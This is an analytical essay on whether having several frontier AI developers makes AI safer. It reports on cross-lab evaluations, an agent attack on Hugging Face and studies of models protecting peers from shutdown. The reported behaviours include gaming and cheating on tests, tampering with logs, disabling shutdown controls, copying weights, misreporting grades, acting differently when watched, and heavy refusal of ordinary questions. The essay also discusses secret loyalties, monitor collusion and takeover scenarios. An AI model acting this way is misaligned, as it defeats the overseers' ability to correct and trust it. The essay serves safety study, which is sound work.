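Researchers could test this by putting each developer's best models in identical sealed computer networks with identical tools. Each model would get several thousand tasks that it could do better by breaking a rule, such as by tampering with the program that scores its work, getting round a limit on internet access or hiding a mistake. They would run every task many times and record which rules each model broke. They could then compare how often two models misbehaved in the same situations with the overlap expected from their separate rates, using a correction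 like Tieman and Markou's. Including several models from each developer would show how much switching developers reduces the overlap. Tieman and Markou name records of agents' actions as an important next test of their diversity measure.

Another experiment could test what causes models to fail in the same way. Researchers would train small models with a deliberately flawed reward and vary, one at a time, whether the models shared data, training methods or one another's outputs. If the same bad behaviour appeared regardless of what the models shared, having separate developers would be little protection against it.

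Such experiments would be less reliable if models recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. Rare failures are a deeper problem. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Suppose two models each break a rule in 1 per cent of situations. If their failures are independent, both will do so in one situation in 10,000, which researchers could check. If each does something catastrophic once in 100,000 situations, both will do so in one in ten billion, which is too rare to check. Researchers could therefore measure how often the models' minor misconduct coincides, but they would have to assume that serious misconduct follows the same pattern.

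### Fewer separate risks

When failures share a cause, containment is less likely to work, but the chance that at least one of six developers' systems fails is slightly lower than if the systems failed independently.

Shared flaws also make warnings more useful. When one developer finds a fault in its system, the others can check their own systems for it, and the same repair may work for all of them. This helps only if the first failure is survivable and the developer tells the others about it.

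Correlation between safeguards is almost an advantage against misuse, because if one model refuses an attacker, the others are then more likely to refuse too. In practice, safeguards seem to differ a good deal, since they held on only two of the four models that FAR.AI tested. Models may therefore make similar mistakes, which hurts containment, while their safeguards still differ enough that attackers can look for a model that will comply.

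The more correlated misalignment is across developers, the less the number of developers matters. A seventh developer that is about as careful as the other six and trains its systems in the same way adds little new risk and little new protection. One that trains its systems very differently adds more of both, so it makes the world safer only if containment works reasonably well.

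## Would rival developers and their AI systems check one another?

Even if models from different developers share many weaknesses, a rival may notice a failure that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. A company can examine a competitor's models, depending on what it is allowed to see and what it gains by looking. An AI system can also monitor another AI system at work, but this check depends on whether the monitor reports what it finds.

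### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests, and they published their results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the tested model's behaviour, usually with no indication of which developer had made the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was enough in most cases. But OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better.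 Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on tests for scheming.

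Both companies published results that made the other look better in some respects, so neither treated the exercise purely as advertising. But it may not have revealed much, since OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

The tests also had limitations. Anthropic did not test o3-pro, which was incompatible with its tools, and it could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Its set-up made OpenAI's models use software tools in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 per cent of conversations. Both companies therefore warned against precise comparisons. By the time the results were published, OpenAI had already begun to replace the models Anthropic tested with GPT-5, which it launched in early August.

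### What does a rival gain by looking?

A company can test a competitor's public models without being invited to. In 2025, Anthropic stress-tested 16 models from several developers and found that some would blackmail officials or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*).

Rivals can't run such tests on a model that its developer has not released. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, and that OpenAI had reduced the agents' refusals for a test. A rival that tested only OpenAI's commercial products would not have tested the prototype.

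Companies have a commercial motive to expose a competitor's faults, since customers may switch and regulators may act. A tester also improves its own tests, as Bowman and colleagues say Anthropic did. But a company that publishes a damning report can expect one in return, or may lose access to the competitor's systems. It may also fear that a scandal at one developer will bring regulation for all of them. Two companies could quite easily settle into saying little about each other's worst problems, but six would find that harder because any one of them could disclose what the others were leaving out.

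A company that can question a rival's model at length can also learn how to copy it. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the 2025 tests, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. One of Anthropic's researchers still hoped such tests would become regular.

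In September 2026, more than a year later, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relays a report that the agreement would cover only commercially available models and forbid either company from keeping data from the tests. The ban on keeping data would make copying harder, but it could also make a tester's findings harder to prove later.

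Such agreements become harder to arrange as the number of developers grows. Three developers make three pairs and six make fifteen, and each pair would need its own terms unless an industry body wrote a common set. Competition law could also become an obstacle if rivals went beyond testing and agreed to hold back a product. Each additional developer is a possible examiner, but also another rival from which the others want to protect their secrets.

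### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

People who do not work for a rival carried out the fullest outside examination of a developer so far. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared a little over six weeks after the attack ended.

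The investigators learned things that no tester could have found through public access to the model. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains in a summary that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on their hacking test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

OpenAI decided how much the investigators could see. The investigators state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, which offers limited reassurance. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, one critic faulted OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

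METR wants much more than six days for a full investigation, which would examine whether copies of a model had colluded, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Hugging Face provided a different check. DeBardeleben notes that it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and that those records were not OpenAI's to edit. Harm that reaches another organisation tends to leave evidence that the developer doesn't control. An accident that stays inside a company leaves no such evidence, so outsiders learn of it only if the company or a whistleblower tells them.

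A competitor might well investigate a frontier developer better than a small non-profit could, since it has more computing power and more people who have trained large models. But competition also gives the developer a strong reason to keep rivals out, and companies are reluctant to admit even neutral evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators stationed inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time, which would also make the two harder to compare.

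Tests have limits even when evaluators have full access. Redwood's Alex Mallen told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are very informative about behaviour outside the tested setting. Catching a failure as it happens requires somebody to watch the system while it works, but people can't read everything that thousands of fast agents do.

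### Drexler's case against collusion

AI systems could monitor one another. The usual objection is that the monitors might collude with the systems they watch and hide their misconduct. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that deceptive collusion among many AI systems is fragile, because it fails if even one of them reports it. Getting every system to join becomes harder as their number and variety grow.

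Drexler's argument that a group of AI systems would be honest depends on the systems differing in design, training and knowledge, not just on their number. It works best if people also give them opposed roles, so that a critic does well by finding faults in another system's plan. People must also limit what the systems can say to one another and stop them from building up a shared history, because colluders need a way to agree on a plan and return favours later.

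Some invented figures show how much depends on those conditions. Suppose each monitor has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent about a dangerous act. If the monitors decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 35 per cent with ten monitors and 4 per cent with thirty. Drexler's approach therefore works even with very unreliable monitors, if there are enough of them and they decide independently.

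Now suppose that half the time the monitors share a reason to stay silent, and that otherwise each has an independent 80 per cent chance of staying silent. Each one is still silent 90 per cent of the time. But the chance that all ten stay silent rises to 55 per cent, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 50 per cent. Monitors that share training and make the same mistakes are closer to this second case.

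The attack on Hugging Face is a discouraging example. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join it, and one of those 500 called another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part. If Drexler is right, one such agent should be enough to expose the rest. But OpenAI was slow to identify the agents as its own, so either none of the 500 warned a person or nobody acted on a warning in time.

However, the agents met hardly any of Drexler's conditions. They ran on models from one developer, they were working on the same test, and nobody had assigned some of them to report on the others. Their message board let them communicate and gave them a shared history. The case is therefore weak evidence against his argument as he stated it. It is stronger evidence that the conditions are hard to maintain, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents and they still found a way to communicate.

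### Models that protected other models

Drexler's argument also assumes that a system has no particular tendency to shield the one it is watching. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models did shield others. The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

In each scenario, a model had to assess another AI system or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other system's shutdown. In one, the model had to grade a year of financial results. The figures showed steady losses, which earned a C under the company's rules, and a C meant shutdown for the AI system responsible. Nobody told the model to save the other system. It learned only how the two had worked together before, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral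 one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer model. They gave misleading assessments, disabled shutdown controls, behaved honestly only when they believed people were watching, or copied the peer's weights to another server. They protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, and the highest rates reached 99 per cent.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives rates for individual models from an earlier version of the study. In the most extreme results, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a cooperative peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Open refusal still obstructs the people in charge, but they know about it and can give the job to another system.

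Some models also resisted their own shutdown more often when a second system was present or mentioned. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 1 per cent of the time when alone and 31 per cent of the time when a peer was present. In a separate experiment, Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found that mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. If this happens outside experiments, telling a system that another AI is monitoring it could make it harder to shut down.

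### Is it solidarity?

The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity", as Rogelberg quotes them. They also considered role-playing and patterns learned from human writing. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, provides the best reason to doubt that AI systems protect one another out of solidarity. The study kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models compared showed no significant difference in how much they protected AI systems and people, which looks more like misplaced mercy than loyalty to other AI systems.

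The size of the effect is also uncertain. The replication repeated the main experiments on five models and usually found, as before, that models gave more protection to more cooperative peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged. The most striking rate, 99.7 per cent, came from this model, whose behaviour has been the least stable.

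Giving models more time to reason increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In one family of Alibaba models, larger versions generally protected peers less than smaller ones, though not at every increase in size. So there is no clear sign that the problem must grow as models improve.

Confusion is a poor explanation for the misbehaviour of at least one model, Kimi K2.5. According to the replication, its written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead in 99 per cent of the cases where it misbehaved. The behaviour also did not depend entirely on artificial test software, because Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights when the researchers ran it in a tool that businesses use to build agents.

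A monitor that hides a fault is equally unreliable whether it does so out of mercy or loyalty, but the motive affects which remedy would work. If the motive is mercy, a developer might fix much of the problem by not telling the monitor what will happen to the system it is grading, just as a courtroom expert can assess a fingerprint without knowing what sentence the defendant faces. This would not help if the monitor itself has to shut the system down.

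### Would a model protect a rival's model?

The most important case for the diversity argument is a model from one developer monitoring a model from another. The published results show that models from several developers protect peers, but they do not establish that GPT, for example, protects Claude. The peers were characters in a scenario, and the models were told mainly about the peers' record of cooperation.

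The models would probably protect a rival developer's model too, because they gave some protection even to peers with a record of being uncooperative and protected human employees about as much as AI systems. Researchers could test this by keeping the history fixed and changing only the name of the peer's developer. A second test should use two real models that exchange messages, because a monitor might respond differently to another system's actual behaviour than to a trust score.

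Yang's results give some reason to hope that changing the monitor would help even if changing the peer does not. Of the four models in that experiment, some quietly overrode the shutdown, some openly refused on moral grounds, and at least one complied fully. A monitoring team that includes a compliant model could report what the others conceal.

### Deliberately mixed reviewers

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes building in such differences on purpose and calls this engineered heterogeneity. The basic rule is that the process that proposes an action should not be its only reviewer. One AI component might draft a change to a physics simulation while another, with access to the diagnostic evidence, criticises it. A gate holds back sensitive changes for further approval. Later, an auditor reads the whole record to see whether the system has gradually weakened its checks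 or expanded its powers.

A second copy of the same model is not a sufficient check on the first. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge reviewing the record didn't report the sabotage because it shared the objection. He therefore wants reviewers to have different goals and information, and developers to rotate roles among models where they can. Using models from different companies also helps, but he warns that because they are trained similarly, they miss many of the same problems.

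Los Alamos has software that works partly this way. Several agents, possibly from different companies, tackle the same task separately, review one another's answers and revise their own. The design is plausible, but DeBardeleben does not measure how much harm it prevents. More reviewers also cost more and produce more false alarms, and a busy company will be tempted to ignore a system that keeps stopping its work.

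Under the proposal, diversity among AI systems would be useful even if no system could defeat another in a fight. Someone who wants three differently built reviewers needs more than one source of models, and if there were only one developer, it would have to create that variety deliberately.

Rivalry makes it harder for developers to use one another's AI systems as reviewers where they would help most. OpenAI is unlikely to send records of an unreleased model to a system running on Anthropic's computers. It could avoid leaks by running another company's open-weight model on its own machines, but those models trail the frontier. It is doubtful that a weaker model can reliably catch a stronger one that is trying to hide something.

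DeBardeleben acknowledges that mixed review can also fail all at once, because a shared vulnerability, misleading information or a common software tool could compromise every component. An attacker might influence several of them, and a capable enough system might learn to manipulate the review. He claims only that the arrangement makes it harder for one component to fail unnoticed and harder to make several fail together. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July. If every reviewer relies on the same log, a system that can alter it can deceive them all, even if different companies built them.

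## Do many developers keep any one group from seizing power?

Rival developers may be poor at noticing one another's faulty systems, but they could still obstruct people who want to take over a country. They only need comparable AI and enough independence to withhold it from the plotters. The diversity argument therefore looks strongest when the danger is power concentration.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's article on merging Western projects, also worked with Lukas Finnveden on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They describe three developments that would help such a group: AI replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, somebody building hidden loyalties into AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to the best systems.

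### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Nobody can seize or hold a country without soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, and engineers to keep the electricity on. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove the need for these people's cooperation if the systems obeyed whoever gave the orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI-controlled militaries could make coups more likely.

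Adding a second or third developer does little by itself to keep a group from seizing power. If an army runs on AI systems from three companies and all of them obey the president without question, the army is as obedient as if one company had supplied them all. Rival developers help if at least one trains its systems to refuse illegal orders and supplies enough of the army for a refusal to matter. They can also sell AI as capable as the government's to courts, legislatures and journalists.

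### Hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. A model with a narrow loyalty might do one fixed thing when a certain phrase appears, while one with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help the actor in every task and decide for itself how to help.

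In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this, and that it happened because the model knew who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites this as an example of what undisclosed favouritism can look like, whether or not anyone planned it.

The agenda also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave narrow loyalties to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. Auditors who could test the models only from the outside, with realistic tools and access, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what form the loyalty took. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, however, says that outside tests could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps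 not once models are better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger's result is a reason to doubt that such tests would catch narrow loyalties. Broad ones may be easier to notice because the model would act on them more often, but nobody knows whether current methods can produce them.

A comparable rival can test a suspicious model from the outside and also supply a separate system to monitor it. Someone who can tamper with a company's training could corrupt its monitoring system too, so the agenda advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get the tools for testing a system from a different source than the system itself. If two monitors disagree about a model, a third can help show which one is wrong.

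But buying from several companies also raises the chance that some of an army's AI systems are disloyal. Suppose plotters have a 10 per cent chance of planting a loyalty in any one company's model without anyone noticing, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An army with one supplier then has a 10 per cent chance that all its systems are disloyal. If it divides its systems equally among three suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least a third of them are disloyal rises to 27 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the loyal systems can stop the rest.

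Competition could make hidden loyalties easier to plant. Forethought concedes that a chief executive in a fierce race would find it easier to justify moving fast without proper checks and balances.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

A group that alone had the best AI could use it to break into government networks, design weapons or plan a takeover. Adding a second comparable developer reduces this risk the most, because the group's opponents can then get similar AI elsewhere. Competition also discourages companies from keeping their best systems to themselves, since they would lose customers to rivals. With a third developer, the group can't restore its monopoly just by buying or shutting down one competitor.

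Even companies with rivals keep their newest systems to themselves for a while. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies now acknowledge that their internal agents are the real frontier of AI capability. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents doing research and engineering at any one time. A rival's internal agents may be just as good, but they help a coup's opponents only if the rival notices the plot and steps in before it succeeds.

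Safeguards against misuse add to the problem, because restrictions that keep dangerous abilities from criminals also limit those abilities to fewer people. If a government or a company's own leaders use GPT-6 Astra without the refusals in its public version, people resisting them with the public version may be outmatched, even though both sides have the same underlying model.

### One Western project or several?

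Forethought's article on a single Western project compares these benefits of competition with its costs. "Western" here mostly means American. The article considers what would happen if the US government merged the existing projects or shut down all but the leading one.

Racing is the most obvious drawback of having several projects, and merging them would reduce it. Forethought expects the reduction to be smaller than it first appears, partly because teams within one project can still race each other. Separate companies can also push one another to be safer.

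Merging American AI projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a longer lead can more easily slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But a single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing could be politically hard even with a comfortable lead.

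The argument about power more clearly favors having many developers. A single project would have more resources than any of the separate ones and less reason to sell advanced AI to everyone else, so the rest of the world would be weaker relative to it. It would also become more entangled with the government, because the president and a limited number of officials would have only one project to deal with. A government could write rules to limit these effects, but a project with enormous power could ignore them. Competing companies would be harder to dissuade from selling to the public, because they would go bankrupt if they stopped.

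A merged project would probably be better protected against theft but also, as Hadshar argued, a more tempting target. Thieves might also attack it earlier. The article suggests that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and money to respond to better security with a bigger effort. Stopping weaker thieves matters most for misuse, because keeping a model from criminals is useful even if a rival government gets it.

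Forethought's tentative best guess is that merging AI projects into one would be a mistake, because of the danger of concentrated power. But Forethought also argues that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

The article lists ways in which this guess could be wrong, and two of them look more serious now than when it appeared in December 2024. One is that China might not have enough computing power to answer an American merger by speeding up. In late 2026, Ahmed expected that chip controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which makes this more plausible. The other is that, without a merger, regulation might do little about racing between Western companies. Pistillo and colleagues found that, as of November 2026, companies' disclosures of how much of their research they had handed to AI were still voluntary and sporadic,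 and each company used its own measures. Regulators would struggle to restrain a race with so little information about it.

Forethought also admits it is unsure whether a merger will happen anyway, since training might become so expensive that only one project can afford it. It doubts this will happen, because if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The presence of at least three developers at the frontier in 2026 is mild evidence for Forethought's view.

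A merger could also spread power out in one unusual case. If separate American companies would leave China so far behind that the United States could dominate the world, merging them into a slow, bureaucratic project might let China keep up. Forethought gives this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions. But the case shows that having more developers in one country can spread power within that country while concentrating it internationally.

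### Could a small lead become decisive?

Rival developers restrain one another only while their capabilities are similar, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap between them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if the rate of growth keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if every company follows the same growth path.

Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. The table shows what happens if the doubling time shrinks while a rival stays exactly four weeks behind the leader.

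| Capability doubles every | Rival's capability as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 84% |
| 4 weeks | 50% |
| 1 week | 6% |

A leader might also use its better AI to lengthen its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a small American lead could compound into a much larger one this way. Companies seem to expect this too. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could become "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. But companies raising money have a reason to say this, and followers can catch up by copying the leader, hiring its staff or stealing its technology.

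Having much better AI is not the same as being able to overpower everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the difference with three lengths of time. The leader needs time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival. The rival starts later by a lag L and needs time D to prepare a defence. The leader can win if

A < L + D.

The attackers in their model are power-seeking AI systems, but the same inequality applies when the attackers are people using AI. In one of their examples, taking the units as days, an attack takes about 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, so the follower is usually ready by day 18 and the leader has about a 0.3 per cent chance of becoming the sole power. In another, an attack takes 6 days, a defence still takes 3 and the lag is 60, so the leader is almost certain to win.

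Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give several reasons why having more developers makes a single winner less likely. Additional developers fill in the gaps between levels of capability, which shortens the lag between one developer and the next. The leader also has to defeat each of them, and dividing its resources slows every attack. An AI system that isn't sure it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. However, if an attack takes a week to prepare, even five developers can't defend themselves against it if they are all two months behind. On this model, the three American leaders of late 2026 could hold one another in check if a decisive attack takes months, but perhaps not if it takes days.

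*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to expect months or longer. Very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's AI but not against one only slightly behind. Military strength may depend mainly on how many important weapons a country has, such as drones, and factories need time to build them. A country with nuclear weapons would also keep its deterrent unless the leader could disable it. These are good objections to a quick conquest of the world, but they are weaker against a coup, because a group that wants to take over its own country can use weapons the country already has.

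### Several companies, one government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. The project would control its AI systems and everything they built, so it would give power back only if it chose to. A private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in this position, because its government starts with far more force than the company has, can monitor it, and can take it over once it becomes dangerously powerful.

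This is reassuring about coups by chief executives, but it shows a weakness in the argument for having many developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American and must obey the US government. If the people who run that government try to use AI to stay in power, three companies may restrain them little better than one. Officials would still have to win over or coerce three sets of managers, and anyone on the three separate staffs could refuse to help or raise the alarm. Officials also have limited attention, as Forethought points out, which makes three companies harder to control than one, though AI assistants could soon make it much easier to supervise all three at once.

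Other countries could provide a check that American companies can't. Forethought suggests they might threaten war, or threaten to withhold components needed to make chips, to get access to the leading project's model weights. The Netherlands has some leverage because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so cutting off components would take effect slowly, and the leading project might need only months. For the risk of a power grab, the number of independent governments with capable AI matters more than the number of companies, and at the end of 2026 there were only two such governments.

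### If rivals join forces

A few developers might also agree to share power instead of checking one another. In 60 BC, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus, three of Rome's most powerful men and often rivals, formed a private alliance because together they could get what the Senate refused each of them. After Crassus died in battle, the other two fought a civil war, and Caesar became dictator.

Additional developers make this kind of alliance harder to form, because there are more people to satisfy and any one of them could expose the plot. They also make it less rewarding, since each member gets a smaller share. With only two or three developers, however, a leader might buy the others' cooperation. A coup could also succeed if rivals merely stood aside, as a company might if it expected the new rulers to protect its business.

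Milder collusion is more likely and harder to recognise. Companies might all keep their best systems from the public, each citing safety, or lobby together against outside inspection. Some of these decisions could be right, but they would leave outsiders as dependent on a small group as a merger would. To outsiders, such collusion also looks much like an agreement to slow down for safety. If companies published the terms of their safety agreements, it would be easier to distinguish them from collusion.

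### War between AI powers

Preventing any one country from dominating can leave several countries that fear one another. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it causes, as a cause of war. An AI race could shift power quickly and in ways that are hard to measure. It could also encourage countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

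The country that is falling behind may have the strongest reason to strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how China might use force, while it still could, to stop the United States from pulling away. *Against racing to AGI* predicts sabotage, and possibly missile strikes on particular targets, by nations about to be left behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival even if the United States did not intend to attack them.

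These arguments are reasons to worry about a growing gap between countries at least as much as about a crowded frontier. Two countries that stay level have less to fear from waiting than two whose relative strength is changing fast. Extra companies within one country make little difference, because Beijing has no more reason to fear five American developers than three unless the extra two increase the American lead. A third country at the frontier would make domination by one power less likely, but it would also add two pairs of countries that could misjudge each other.

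### Losing control without a coup

Many powers could also lose control to AI together, without any person or system seizing it. In this scenario, often called gradual disempowerment, competing organisations keep replacing people with AI because those that don't will fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe how this is happening inside AI companies.

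They divide the handover of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. AI already does most of the work. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday in November 2026, and Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. AI also does most of the review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. Decision-making has changed least. People still set overall research directions and approve the most consequential steps.

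Competition makes each further step in automation harder to resist, because a process can run only as fast as its slowest part (Amdahl's law). If AI did its share of the work instantly, a company whose staff still did half of the original work would move twice as fast as before. Cutting the human share from 50 to 40 per cent would raise its speed to two and a half times the original, while cutting it from 20 to 10 per cent would raise it from five times to ten. The last few people therefore slow the company the most, even though they may be the only ones who could notice that something was wrong. Anthropic already reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human.

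A company without rivals would feel less pressure to replace people with AI, although doing so would still save it money. The added pressure is a drawback of having many developers, and a balance of power does not reduce it. Three companies could keep one another from taking over while all handing their decisions to AI systems with the same unintended aims.

The evidence so far comes only from AI research, where AI companies know the technology best and have the most to gain from speed. Armies, courts and ministries may hand over decisions to AI much more slowly, or refuse to. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028, but companies' forecasts about their own products are weak evidence of how other institutions will use AI.

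### Are people still in control?

The case against a single project assumes that whoever runs the project also controls its AI. A misaligned AI could do equally terrible things whether a dictator or an elected government owned it, so ownership would matter less. Forethought's researchers acknowledge that they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and that they have not modelled the trade-off between misalignment and power concentration.

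Some invented figures show how much depends on that estimate. Suppose that if people keep control of AI, the chance that a small group seizes power is 5 per cent with several projects and 15 per cent with one. Suppose also that merging the projects reduces the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter, and that both outcomes are equally bad.

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Total risk with several projects | Total risk with one project |
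|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 21.4% |
| 32% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 46.9% |

With these figures, someone who shares Forethought's view of misalignment should oppose the merger, while someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above about one in three should support it, even if they agree about everything else. But supporting the merger makes sense only if it would make AI takeover substantially less likely, which Forethought doubts. If a merger has no effect on that risk, having several projects is safer however likely misalignment is.

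A human power grab could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take control. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with weapons, surveillance and government, and they will probably have removed the soldiers and officials who could have restrained it. If their AI turns out to be misaligned, they will already have completed most of the steps it needed to take over. A rival strong enough to deter them would therefore also block one of the easier ways for AI to take control.

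## Should there be fewer developers, or a minimum standard for all?

Governments can try to reduce the number of developers or to make each one safer. Either kind of policy can change four things: how many developers there are, how likely the least careful one is to fail, how often someone contains a failure, and how easily a small group could seize power. A merger mainly affects the number of developers and how easily a small group could seize power. A minimum standard, a safety requirement that every near-frontier developer must meet, mainly affects how likely the least careful developer is to fail.

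Suppose again that two developers each have a 2 per cent chance of failure and a careless third has a 20 per cent chance. Somebody contains half of all failures when there are several developers, and none when there is only one. Suppose also that a small group has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power when there are several developers and a 15 per cent chance when there is one.

| Policy | Uncontained failure | Power grab | Either |
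|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.8% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Standard that halves the careless developer's risk | 6.9% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Standard that brings it down to 2% | 3.0% | 5% | 7.8% |
| Merger, run as carefully as the best | 2.0% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Merger, run as carelessly as the worst | 20.0% | 15% | 32.0% |

With these invented figures, a well-run merger prevents the most failures but is no better overall than doing nothing, because it makes a power grab more likely. A standard that works leaves a much lower total risk than either. If the standard only halves the careless developer's risk and nobody can contain failures, the total rises to 17.9 per cent, slightly worse than the well-run merger. The choice depends on whether a standard would change the careless developer's behaviour and on who would run the merged project.

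### An international project

Forethought tentatively opposed a single Western project because it could concentrate power, but it has also published a design for an international project meant to limit that danger. The design, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), borrows heavily from Intelsat, the body governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

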